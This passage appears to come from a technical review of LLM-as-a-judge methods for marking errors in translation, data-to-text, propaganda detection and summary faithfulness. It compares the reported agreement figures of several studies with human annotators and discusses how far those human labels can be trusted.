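To calculate ψ, the method takes the difference e between the model's score and the human score for each of the two translations. The penalty is e²/10 if the difference is at most 5 points, and |e| − 2.5 if it is larger. ψ is the average of the two penalties, divided by 5. Suppose people gave the translations 80 and 40. If the model gives 82 and 45, the penalties are 0.4 and 2.5, and ψ is 0.29. If it gives 100 and 99, the order is still right, but ψ is 7.4 and the reward is much lower. The light penalty for small differences keeps the model from fitting noise in the human scores.

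Tan and colleagues describe this as training without error annotations. The model doesn't need to be given any, but the preferences and the human scores both come from professional translators' error marks in WMT's 2020 MQM data. The results therefore don't show that quick preferences from ordinary users would work as well.

In one of their comparisons, the 7B model rewarded only for the correct order had an accuracy of 87.6% at ranking systems and a segment accuracy of 52.7%. Adding the penalty for inaccurate scores raised these to 89.1% and 54.8%. This suggests that a developer who has only preferences would lose a little accuracy, if her preferences were as careful as these.

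On WMT's 2022 data, the 32B model ranked 91.6% of system pairs correctly, compared with 89.8% for GPT-4 with direct scoring. The two were about equal on segments. On the 2023 data, averaging six runs instead of using one raised the 14B model's mean of system and segment accuracy from 73.0% to 74.9%. GPT-4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt also scored 74.9%.

The smallest model, the 7B, wrongly gave high scores to copies of the source text submitted as translations. Its scores averaged 77 out of 100 with a reference and 90 without one, while the 32B model's averaged 3 and 1. A set of preferences between ordinary translations contains few copies, so the training may never have penalised this fault.

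The reward also ignores the analysis that comes before the scores. A model can give wrong reasons for the right ranking and still receive the full reward. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well the source and translation supported 900 of these analyses. The average ratings for the three model sizes were 77 to 80 out of 100. They also tried penalizing poor explanations, which barely changed the accuracy of the scores.

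A more practical check was whether the analyses helped a model improve its translations. Qwen2.5-32B's translations scored 70.9 on xCOMET, 72.0 after the model revised them without help, and 73.2 after it revised them with Remedy-R's analysis. The analyses seem useful, although xCOMET is itself an automatic metric.

Tan and colleagues tested Remedy-R only on translation. Its approach could suit dialogue, where preferences are the most common human judgements, but a preference for one chatbot reply may depend on tone or length as much as on errors. Remedy-R's analysis also has no fixed list of spans and severities, so a developer who needs those would have to train for them separately.

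### Learning from a model's own consensus

A judge doesn't always need a separate teacher. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, trained Qwen3-30B on its own annotations of translations:

1. The model annotates the same translation 256 times, with settings that make its answers vary.
2. A program compares each error list with all the others, using a variant of F1 that copes with empty lists.
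3. The list that agrees best with the others on average becomes the label for that translation.
4. The researchers train the model on these labels and repeat the process.

Suppose there were only five lists for the sentence about Ms Weber. Three marked "confirmed" and "are", one marked "because", and one marked the whole sentence. The program would choose the list with "confirmed" and "are". This tends to remove false alarms that appear in only one list.

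As a fair comparison, Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on the same translations from WMT's 2020–2023 data, but with the human labels. The table shows how well each version agreed with the human MQM annotations from 2024. All versions used the same basic training method.

| Training | Ranking systems | Ranking segments | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.396 |
| Human labels | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.454 |
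| Own consensus, one round | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| Own consensus, two rounds | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.560 |
| Own consensus, three rounds | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.577 |

Training the model on its own labels made it better at finding errors than training it on human labels, even though people had also made the test labels. Lyu and colleagues point to inconsistency among annotators as a weakness of human labels. In the test set, people marked 24,500 errors, a model trained on human labels marked about 17,000, and one version trained on its own consensus marked 35,600.

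The gain in ranking systems is less certain. Of nine versions trained with different methods and numbers of rounds, only one was significantly better than the untrained model in all three language pairs. By the third round, the model's annotations had become so similar that there was little left to choose between, and its ranking of segments had worsened, though its F1 had risen slightly.

The test for spans favours this method, because the method selected its labels with almost the same measure that the test used. Lyu and colleagues tried only one base model and only translation. The method also needed a lot of computing. Training all the versions in the study took ten weeks on 48 graphics processors, mostly to generate the samples.

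A consensus can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model overlooks a missing petition in nearly all of 256 attempts, the chosen list won't include that error either, and training will make the model miss it more consistently.

*North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on its translation model, says that training on human error labels alone was only slightly better than the baseline, perhaps because the labels were inconsistent. The team switched to labels from a strong LLM judge and used only errors that occurred in real translations, not planted ones.

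### Inheriting the teacher's idea of an error

A judge trained on an LLM's annotations learns that LLM's standard for what counts as an error. If the LLM never marks trivial details in a summary as errors, the judge probably won't either, even if readers want those details left out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a judge trained by a single LLM also inherits that LLM's preference for long answers and, when comparing two answers, for the one in a particular position in the prompt.

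Judges trained on a teacher model's data favour that model's own texts regardless of quality, according to *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). If a developer trains a judge on GPT annotations and then uses it to compare summaries by GPT and Claude, the result may be biased towards GPT.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) includes a test for bias in LLM judges that needs no human error labels. The paper trains copies of a small model, each on texts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then has each of those three LLMs compare the copies' outputs. An LLM is probably biased if it prefers the copy trained on its own texts more often than the other LLMs do.

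Agreement between a teacher and its student is weak evidence that either is right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that related models may agree because one inherited the other's way of deciding. Results from TIGERScore hint at this. GPT-4 found no invented or false claims in 89% of a sample of TIGERScore's annotations, while human experts accepted only 64% of its explanations. The human check is more trustworthy, but the two checks used different questions and samples, so the gap doesn't directly measure GPT-4's leniency.

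*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human labels also inherit biases and inconsistencies, and the results from Cohere and from Lyu and colleagues support this. But random disagreements between annotators partly cancel out, while a teacher model that gets the task wrong makes the same mistake each time. A student model trained on labels from the LLMs that accepted the wrong variety of Arabic in Almaghout and colleagues' study would have learned to accept it too.

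Using several teachers should help if their faults differ. OpeNLGauge uses five, and the *Assistant-Guided* method adds a second, smaller model that doesn't share the teacher's bias toward its own texts. Adding teachers helps less with faults that most LLMs share. In Fox and colleagues' study, all eight versions of a judge did poorly on omissions, so five teachers may all miss the same omission.

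The best reply is that TIGERScore and OpeNLGauge both agree with human ratings far better than the same models did before training, on tasks for which they had no human error labels. Their teacher models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably supply better annotations. However, most of these tests cover only the scores. The evidence that the error marks are valid outside translation comes mainly from checks of TIGERScore's 350 annotations and the 40 basketball reports, and neither check compared the judges' marks with a full set of human marks.

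## The same procedure on translation, data-to-text and news articles

*LLMs as Span Annotators* comes closest to directly testing error marking across tasks. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues used one prompt format to have LLMs mark errors in translations and in texts written from data, and propaganda techniques in news articles, then compared the LLMs' marks with human ones. The strongest LLMs agreed with qualified crowdworkers on data-to-text about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but they did much worse than the experts on propaganda.

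### Three tasks and one prompt format

In data-to-text generation, a system turns structured data into prose. Suppose a weather record for Tuesday gives a high of 14 °C, no rain and strong wind, and the system writes "Tuesday will be dry and calm, with a high of 16 °C, perfect for the town festival." An annotator can mark "calm" and "16 °C" because they contradict the record, and "the town festival" because no festival is in the record.

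The news task is less like translation because people wrote the articles and the annotator looks for persuasion techniques, not mistakes. The labels come from the corpus described in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019). They cover eighteen techniques, including loaded language (emotionally charged wording), whataboutism (answering criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy) and the straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view). The researchers chose only techniques recognisable from the article alone, so the judge has no source to check against, as with a short story.

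| | Translation | Data-to-text | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to mark | Translation errors | Errors in texts written from data | Propaganda techniques |
| Labels | Minor or major | Types of error | 18 techniques |
| Human annotators | Professional translators | Qualified crowdworkers | Professional annotators |
| Human agreement level | None | Measured on the same task | Taken from the 2019 corpus |

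Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues also varied the prompt. Including annotation guidelines helped, while worked examples gave mixed results. Popov and colleagues later found that in translation, only examples that several experts had agreed on helped consistently, which may explain the mixed results.

*Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* similarly reports that GPT-4 did better when the prompt gave it more annotation context. GPT-4 also agreed more closely with experts when it acted as a consolidator, reviewing other annotators' work and deciding on the final labels. LLMs may therefore be more useful for checking proposed annotations than for finding every instance themselves.

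### Measuring agreement on marks

The study uses F1 and gamma (γ). Gamma pairs two annotators' marks so that they differ as little as possible in position and label. It then corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Gamma suits propaganda because it can handle overlapping marks, and one passage can contain several techniques. For example, a sentence that casts doubt on a politician may also call him names. Gamma is also strict, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean that two annotators agree on 30% of their marks.

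If neither annotator marks anything in a text, gamma has no marks to pair up, so the study scores agreement on texts with no errors separately. This score matters because a judge that marks errors in every text might annotate flawed forecasts well and still be useless for identifying the ones that need no correction.

### How far below the experts

On propaganda, the best LLM reached a gamma of 0.16, and the study compares this with 0.31 for experts. The 0.31 comes from a trial in which four professional annotators each marked the same six articles. For the full corpus of 451 articles, Da San Martino and colleagues split the annotators into two pairs. The members of a pair worked separately at first, then met with a consolidator to discuss every mark and settle the final labels. This produced several other possible yardsticks:

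| Marks compared | γ, with labels |
|---|---|
| Best LLM and human labels | 0.16 |
| Four professionals, six trial articles | 0.31 |
| First pair of professionals, full corpus | 0.24 |
| Second pair of professionals, full corpus | 0.28 |
| Each professional and the final labels | 0.39 to 0.74 |

The LLM's agreement is about half of the trial figure, 57% to 67% of the agreement within the two pairs, and 22% to 41% of the agreement in the last row. The last row is a demanding standard because the annotators helped decide the final labels and so agreed with many of them. *ProBel* (2026), a newer propaganda dataset with 23 techniques, reports similar agreement between individual annotators and consolidated labels, at 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. The best LLM is below the experts on all of these measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which measure a researcher chooses.

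Agreement between the professionals was low more often because one annotator had missed something than because they had different ideas of what each technique means. When Da San Martino and colleagues ignored the labels and compared only the marked words, agreement (gamma) rose only from 0.24 to 0.30 for one pair and from 0.28 to 0.34 for the other.

In the first round, 11,122 marks came from only one of the two professional annotators in a pair. After discussion, 5,921 of these (53%) became final labels, and they make up about four-fifths of the 7,485 labels in the finished corpus. So if an LLM marks a technique that one professional didn't, that is only weak evidence of a false alarm. The consolidated labels are a better test, though two annotators can still overlook the same passage.

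The long list of techniques also leaves some with very few examples. Loaded language and name-calling make up just over half of the labels, while the straw man appears 15 times in the whole corpus, so an overall result barely reflects whether a judge can recognise a straw man. LLMs do poorly on rare categories in translation too. In Almaghout and colleagues' test on WMT's 2023 labels, all four LLMs had an F1 of 0.00 for untranslated text, compared with 0.12 between people.

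### Checking marks without knowing who made them

Comparing LLM marks with human marks can't show which are right when they disagree, so the study also had checkers judge marks without knowing whether a person or an LLM had made them. They accepted 49.5% of 216 LLM marks and 45.3% of 108 human marks.

The published abstract concludes that LLMs "make errors at a similar rate as skilled crowdworkers". The numbers are consistent with this conclusion but support it only weakly. With samples this small, a gap of about four points could easily be chance, and the true difference could also be ten points in the LLMs' favour or a few points against them.

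The two percentages also cover different tasks, since the LLM marks come from two tasks and the human marks only from data-to-text. A fair comparison would use data-to-text alone, but the pooled 49.5% doesn't show how often LLM marks were accepted there. If half of the LLM marks came from each task, the acceptance rate could be 60% on data-to-text and 39% on the other task, which would make the LLMs clearly more accurate than the crowdworkers. It could also be 39% on data-to-text and 60% on the other, which would make them less accurate.

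The LLM marks that the checkers accepted overlapped with human marks by only 24%, so the LLMs mostly found real problems that the human annotators hadn't marked. If the 24% is a share of marks, about 26 of the roughly 107 accepted LLM marks would match a human mark, and an ordinary F1 calculation would count the other 81 as false alarms.

Invalid human marks lower a judge's measured recall. If only 45% of the marks are valid, even a perfect judge would have a recall of at most 0.45. A low F1 on data-to-text can therefore come from poor human labels as well as from a poor judge.

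The LLMs are still not good annotators. About half of their marks failed the check, so an editor who followed them all would spend much of her time on phrases that were fine. Experts accepted 83% of OpeNLGauge's marks on basketball reports, but the texts and checking rules were different. Neither check counts the errors that everyone missed.

### Why the tasks are hard to compare

The study reports how closely human annotators agree with each other on data-to-text and gives a rough estimate for propaganda. It has no such figure for translation because each text had only one set of human marks.

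Other studies can fill the gap only approximately. Almaghout and colleagues found that ordinary LLM judges reached about two-thirds of human agreement on WMT's 2025 ESA labels, and more on its MQM labels. Combined with the results above, this would rank data-to-text first at about 100%, translation second and propaganda last. This ranking doesn't mean that LLMs are better at judging data-to-text than translation, because the human baselines differ in quality. The data-to-text baseline comes from crowdworkers, and the checkers rejected more than half of the crowdworkers' marks they examined, so it is easier to match than a baseline from professional translators.

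The number of labels also differs. On translation, the judge chooses between two severities, while on propaganda it chooses among eighteen techniques, some of which require it to follow an argument. A drop in performance from one task to the other could come from the longer list, the lack of a source, the annotators' greater expertise or the subject itself. To separate these causes, a researcher could rerun the propaganda task without labels or have professionals annotate the data-to-text outputs.

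The LLMs date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, particularly on propaganda, where there was the most room to improve. They would not necessarily score much higher on data-to-text, because many of the human annotations there are doubtful.

### The same method on hotel descriptions

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study in which the travel company trivago took part, used the same kind of error marking on hotel highlights, which are short texts that an LLM writes from a hotel's description and reviews. The scheme had three error types: "incorrect" for claims that contradict the description, "non-checkable" for claims that don't appear in it, and "misleading" for information taken out of context. Promotional phrases such as "a local gem" didn't count as errors.

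The researchers recruited 124 crowdworkers to annotate 496 pairs of descriptions and highlights, with two workers per pair. The table shows F1 for any overlap and, separately, for overlap with the same error type. Each figure is the average of the F1 scores against the two sets of human annotations.

| Descriptions and matching rule | Between people | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, any overlap | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
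| Long, same error type | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Short, any overlap | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Short, same error type | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no LLM reached the human level. That holds for long descriptions, but on short ones GPT-4o's F1 was about as high as the agreement between people. It reached that score by marking 298 spans, while the two groups of people marked 144 and 161. Its recall was therefore high, but only about a fifth of its marks overlapped a human one, and the researchers found many of its reasons nonsensical. A third model, o3-mini, made few marks, which were accurate, but it missed most of the errors.

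The human level means little here. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, which were highlights with an obvious planted error, such as a view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Specialists from the company then examined 60 of the human marks and found no actual error in 32, so only 47% were valid, close to the 45.3% for crowdworkers in Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues' check. The workers seem to have marked claims as errors when they couldn't quickly find those claims in a long description. Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention check, so they were more dependable than most of the workers on obvious errors.

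The specialists thought the 28 real errors among those 60 marks differed in severity, which a raw error count would not show. They thought 13 were unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause some, and only two were likely to lead to a demand for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation.

The LLMs unexpectedly marked more errors when the researchers told them to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct highlight. A developer who changes a prompt to reduce false alarms should therefore count the marks again.

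Simpler methods did fairly well at the easier task of detecting whether a highlight contains any unsupported claim. The test used 120 highlights, each judged by about 20 people who passed an attention check. The share of words a highlight had in common with the description correlated at 0.63 with the share of people who saw no problem. A small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another reached 0.67, but an older model of the same type reached only 0.08. These methods can help decide which texts to examine, but they don't show what is wrong with a text.

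The human annotation cost almost £800 including pilots, while two or three runs of each LLM on about 500 examples cost less than $100 in total. *LLMs as Span Annotators* also reports that each LLM annotation costs a fraction of a human one. A developer with a budget for human annotation might do better to hire a few careful annotators than many quick ones.

### Newer judges for data-to-text

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used two newer LLMs, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark errors in data-to-text outputs. The texts describe ice hockey games, weather forecasts, phones, health statistics and general facts. None has a reference text, as is common when a developer starts on a new task.

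The two judges' error counts correlated at 0.666 for individual texts and 0.955 for whole systems. Either judge would rank the systems similarly, but a developer looking for the worst forecasts could get quite different lists from the two. These figures measure only reliability. Song and colleagues also carried out a human validation.

The percentage of texts flagged as flawed can hide such disagreements. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek on the same five subjects, in which human annotators and GPT-4 each found at least one error in more than 80% of the texts written by small open models. When errors are that common, a judge that calls every text flawed is right more than 80% of the time. Such a result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's ability unless the judge also locates the errors.

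Data-to-text also varies in how closely it resembles translation. In this collection, the general facts average 122 tokens per input, so a writer can mention most of them. The weather records average 3,294 tokens, and a forecast has to leave out most of the numbers, so the judge has to decide which omissions matter, as it does with a summary.

If the error scheme ignores omissions, a system can lower its error count by writing less, so Song and colleagues also measured how much of the data each text covered. They trained one version of a model on restaurant descriptions before adapting it to the new subjects. On some of the simpler subjects, this version made about as few errors as the one they preferred but covered much less of the data.

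## Evidence from summarisation

A summary can say something that the source doesn't support, or it can be true but choose the wrong content or put it in a confusing order. Many evaluations combine these failures in one rating. In the newsletter example, "The council will close the library in March" is false, because the article gives June. "Councillors met at 6 pm. Repairing the library roof would cost £2 million" is true, but a resident who reads it doesn't learn that the library is closing.

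A false date in a summary resembles a translation error, because a judge can compare the claim with the source and mark the wrong word. An omitted fact is harder to treat this way, because every summary leaves things out and somebody must first decide which facts matter. Researchers usually call agreement with the source faithfulness or consistency, and divide how well a summary selects and presents facts into completeness, relevance and coherence.

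### How well judges find unsupported statements

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) checks the two qualities with separate prompts. For faithfulness, an LLM labels each sentence of the summary with one of seven error types, "other error" or "no error". The score is the share of sentences without an error. The labels don't include severity, so a three-sentence summary scores 67% whether one sentence has a wrong date or is wholly invented.

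The LLM judge was tested on FRANK, a collection of 2,246 news summaries in which people labelled the errors in each sentence. Agreement among the three annotators had a kappa of 0.58. The test measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 91.8% and the open-weight Llama 3 70B 92.0%.

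Naming the type of error was much harder. GPT-4o chose the same type as people 53% of the time, averaged over the seven types, where guessing would give 14%. It did best on content that isn't in the article (71%) and worst on wrong links between statements (42%). A developer can therefore trust such a judge more to find a bad sentence than to identify the type of error in it.

FRANK's summaries come from systems older than today's LLMs, and LLMs make subtler mistakes. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had two linguists mark unsupported spans in summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one unsupported span. The researchers then had ChatGPT look for errors in these summaries and in those of smaller, older systems. The table gives ChatGPT's balanced accuracy at deciding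 whether a summary contains any error.

| Prompt, with worked examples | Older systems | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the summary is consistent | 72% | 62% |
| Mark spans, then check each one | 72% | 65% |
| Mark spans with a separate prompt for each error type, then check | 76% | 70% |

Marking errors made almost no difference on the older systems unless each error type had its own prompt. On the LLM summaries, it added three points with a general prompt and nearly nine with a separate prompt for each type. Separate prompts need many more LLM calls, which may account for some of that gain. FineSurE's results on FRANK fit the same pattern. Its scores for single summaries had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, while G-Eval, a direct-scoring judge, reached 0.84. Marking errors may help most when the errors are hard to see.

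Even the best of these prompts was poor at locating errors. Its span F1 on the LLM summaries was 0.33, compared with 0.67 between the two linguists. ChatGPT is an old model, though, so this result isn't a good guide to how well a current judge would do.

### Errors in summaries of conversations

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges. Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and two experienced annotators checked each summary for ten types of error. The researchers settled disagreements between the annotators.

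The error types have two levels, because a summary of a conversation has to report who said what, and in what order, as well as the content. The upper level covers whole turns and speakers, and the lower level covers details within a turn. If a caller asks when the library closes and the assistant asks "Which branch?" before answering, a summary that puts the answer before the assistant's question has an upper-level error, and one that gives the wrong closing time has a lower-level error.

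The next table shows the judges' balanced accuracy at identifying faulty sentences or, for missing turns, the turns the summary left out. Each judge checked for one error type at a time.

| Level | Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns and speakers | Turns in the wrong order | 65% | 64% | 62% | 53% |
| | Turn left out | 82% | 58% | 67% | 55% |
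| | Words given to the wrong speaker | 70% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| | Speaker's claim reported as fact | 87% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Within a turn | Details wrongly linked | 67% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| | Changed meaning | 59% | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| | Remark that nobody made | 66% | 66% | 70% | 47% |
| | Added explanation | 73% | 78% | 77% | 71% |

The table omits two error types. The first, assumptions about a speaker's gender or other identity, never occurred. The second counts every detail the summary leaves out, however small. Annotators found it in 73% of the summaries, and Ramnath and colleagues thought it too harsh to use for testing judges.

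GPT-5 reached 82% on missing turns, which is surprisingly high because judges usually do badly on omissions. The judge checked whether the summary mentioned each turn of the conversation, much as it would with a list of key facts. This procedure isn't enough by itself for a high score, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 58% with it.

All four judges were weak at detecting changed meaning, a category that covers exaggerations, questions turned into statements and misread idioms. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models leave unmarked some changes that the study's fairly strict annotators counted as errors. The judges were also better at detecting some faults than at locating them. GPT-5 was 78% accurate at deciding whether a summary had turns in the wrong order, but only 65% accurate at finding the sentences involved.

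The researchers also compared four ways of defining a hallucination (any invented or distorted content) in the prompt. The first is a plain definition: the sentence contradicts the conversation or adds something new. The others are lists of error types from TofuEval, FineSurE and DIAL-SUMMER. These are the balanced accuracies for whole summaries:

| Definition in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
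|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain definition | 66.1% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| TofuEval's list | 62.9% | 64.8% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| FineSurE's list | 67.2% | 66.5% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| DIAL-SUMMER's list | 67.2% | 68.4% | 61.0% | 63.3% |

DIAL-SUMMER's list raised Claude's and Qwen's scores by about three points over the plain definition and GPT-5's by one, but it lowered Llama's. All four judges were best at finding the faulty sentences when they used this list, though its lead over the next best definition was only 0.2 to 2.7 points. The annotators had used the same list, which gave it an advantage. The wording of the categories seems to matter much less here than the difficulty of the texts.

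With FineSurE's list of error categories, GPT-5 classified sentences in this collection with a balanced accuracy of 60%. GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, had reached 86% on FRANK with essentially the same categories. The newer summaries contain fewer crude mistakes, and their annotators were stricter, finding at least one hallucination in 70% of the summaries. A judge's accuracy on old news summaries is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on a current LLM's output.

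### Human labels that overlook errors

FRANK and DIAL-SUMMER have labels for each sentence, but most faithfulness benchmarks have only one label for each summary. By the usual definition, a single false sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) investigated whether annotators apply this definition.

Five open-weight models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and each summary was scored by the minimum and the mean of its sentence judgements. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is false, while the mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two true sentences and one false one has a mean of 0.67. If the human annotators rejected a summary for a single false sentence, the minimum should match their labels better. But the mean matched better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

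The minimum is also more sensitive to mistakes by the judge, since one false alarm changes it from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst model disagreed on up to 29%. They calculated that these rates are too low to explain the result.

One of the two clear cases is weaker than it looks because it comes from HaluEval, which *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists as annotated by ChatGPT rather than people. Better evidence comes from summaries in the other three benchmarks that people had accepted but all five models rejected. These made up 2% and 7% of the accepted summaries in two of the benchmarks, and 40% in the third. An annotator reread 51 sentences that every model had flagged and found that 37 were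 unfaithful.

Errors that human annotators miss can affect which judge researchers choose. Suppose the only error in a six-sentence summary is the closing month, given as March, and the annotator marks the summary as correct. A strict judge that marks "March" as an error loses a point for disagreeing with the human label, while a lenient judge that accepts it gains one. A leaderboard based on such labels may rank the lenient judge higher.

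Careful annotators miss errors too. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a collection of story summaries, experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the original annotators had passed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Agreement between the original labels and those from two more thorough methods was only fair, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4. Using more than one labelling method can therefore reveal errors that more annotators of the same kind might miss.

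### Plausible statements that the source doesn't make

Annotators sometimes disagree because they require different amounts of evidence, not because one of them overlooked an error. In one of Ferracane and colleagues' conversations, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither of them says so, though most readers would assume it. An annotator will mark "son" as an error if they want evidence for every word, but not if they read the summary as Greg and Betsy would.

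Ferracane and colleagues use the term "circumstantial inference" for a claim that the source suggests but doesn't state. These inferences accounted for about 38% of the errors they found in LLM summaries, but only 1% of those in summaries by BART, an older system. So researchers built many of the existing benchmarks before this type of error became common. The harm it does depends on the setting. Guessing that two people are parents does little harm in a summary of a chat, but guessing that a patient has diabetes because a doctor discussed blood sugar could do a great deal.

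Outside knowledge causes a similar problem. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the two mean the same thing, but other readers would have to look it up.

Ding and colleagues deal with this by adding classes between faithful and unfaithful. With D for the source document and E for knowledge of the world, a sentence s falls into one of these classes:

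- Supported: D alone implies s.
- Contradicting: D implies that s is false.
- Out-dependent: D doesn't imply s, but D and E together do.
- Fabricated: D doesn't contradict s, but even D and E together don't imply it.

They further divide supported sentences into explicit and implicit, and have a class for sentences that state no facts. If a sentence has two reasonable readings that belong in different classes, they call it ambiguous. An annotator who chooses "out-dependent" must cite a web page that supports the claim, which makes the decision easier to check than a judgement about what most people know.

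In their collection of 2,044 sentences, about 9% were out-dependent, averaged over the LLMs that wrote them. Even GPT-5 contradicted the source or made something up in about 6% of its sentences. These proportions are large enough to distort agreement figures. Suppose 6 sentences in 100 are plainly wrong and 9 more need outside knowledge. A strict annotator marks all 15, and a lenient one marks only the 6 that are wrong. Even if they agree about every fact, the F1 between them is only 0.57.

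LLM judges have trouble with the same cases. FaithBench, a benchmark with marked spans, has a "benign" class for additions that readers would accept and a "questionable" class for cases where people may disagree. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that people agree poorly on both. The best judge in that paper, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, but judges often classified benign additions as consistent with the source. Ding and colleagues think FaithBench's definitions are too vague to apply reliably, and they found labelling mistakes in both classes.

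Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, prefer to set ambiguous summaries aside before scoring faithfulness. They list 16 types of ambiguity. In one example, a summary refers to "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". If this means that Trump commented on both subjects, the summary is unfaithful, because the article reports no comments by him on Brexit. If it means Brexit as a separate topic from Trump's comments on climate change, the summary is faithful.

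They also propose finding errors and ambiguities through a debate between LLMs. Half of the LLMs start from an assigned belief that the summary is faithful and half from an assigned belief that it isn't, regardless of what they would conclude themselves. The two sides argue for several rounds, and other LLMs settle any remaining disagreement. The researchers had noticed that an LLM can often point to a real error when told that the summary is unfaithful, even one it would otherwise have missed.

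Because of these cases, an error scheme for summaries must specify how much the writer may infer, whereas a translation annotator can usually just ask whether the meaning is the same. How much inference is acceptable depends on how the summary will be used. Ramnath and colleagues leave users to decide whether reporting a speaker's claim as fact counts as an error, because it matters more in a bank's customer records than in a casual chat.

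For the newsletter, the developer could give reasonable inferences their own category and use MQM's neutral severity, which carries no penalty. She would still see them and could change the penalty later without annotating the texts again. For medical notes, she could rate the same category as major. Contradictions and additions may also deserve different weights. In Schmidtová and colleagues' sample of hotel texts, claims that contradicted the description were the most likely to harm the business, followed by claims that didn't appear in it.

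### Judging what a summary includes

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced G-Eval, the usual example of direct scoring for summaries. GPT-4 reasons through the evaluation step by step, then fills in a form with a score for a quality such as relevance. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, a far higher correlation than earlier methods achieved. Liu and colleagues warned that such judges may favour text written by LLMs.

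FineSurE instead compares the summary with a list of key facts. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that contain a key fact. The newsletter has four key facts: the decision, the date, the reason and the residents' response. The flawed library summary conveys only the decision, so its completeness is 25%. Only the first of its two sentences contains a key fact, so its conciseness is 50%. The wrong month lowers both completeness and faithfulness, so adding the scores together counts that error twice.

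Song, Su and colleagues compared the two methods on REALSumm, a collection from *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) that contains 2,500 news summaries by 25 systems. The table shows correlations with human judgements, using Pearson's r for single summaries and a rank correlation for systems. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Method | Completeness, summaries | Completeness, systems | Conciseness, summaries | Conciseness, systems |
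|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| FineSurE, key facts from people | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FineSurE, key facts from GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

FineSurE does much better than G-Eval at evaluating single summaries. The version with human key facts has an unfair advantage because people judged completeness with the same list of facts. The version with key facts from GPT-4 is a better comparison, and it still does much better than G-Eval on single summaries. This version and G-Eval do equally well at ranking systems by completeness.

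G-Eval has no scores for completeness or conciseness, so the researchers used its scores for coherence and relevance instead. They also tried versions of G-Eval with prompts rewritten for completeness and conciseness and with key facts added, and report that FineSurE still performed much better. This suggests that checking key facts one by one helps, beyond having a list of them.

Information about which facts matter probably still explains part of the gap. When people haven't listed the key facts, FineSurE can take them from a reference summary, which shows what one human writer thought important. G-Eval normally lacks this information, and even ROUGE-1, which uses a reference, beat G-Eval on single summaries. A developer without references has to write a rule for choosing key facts or have someone list them for a sample of articles.

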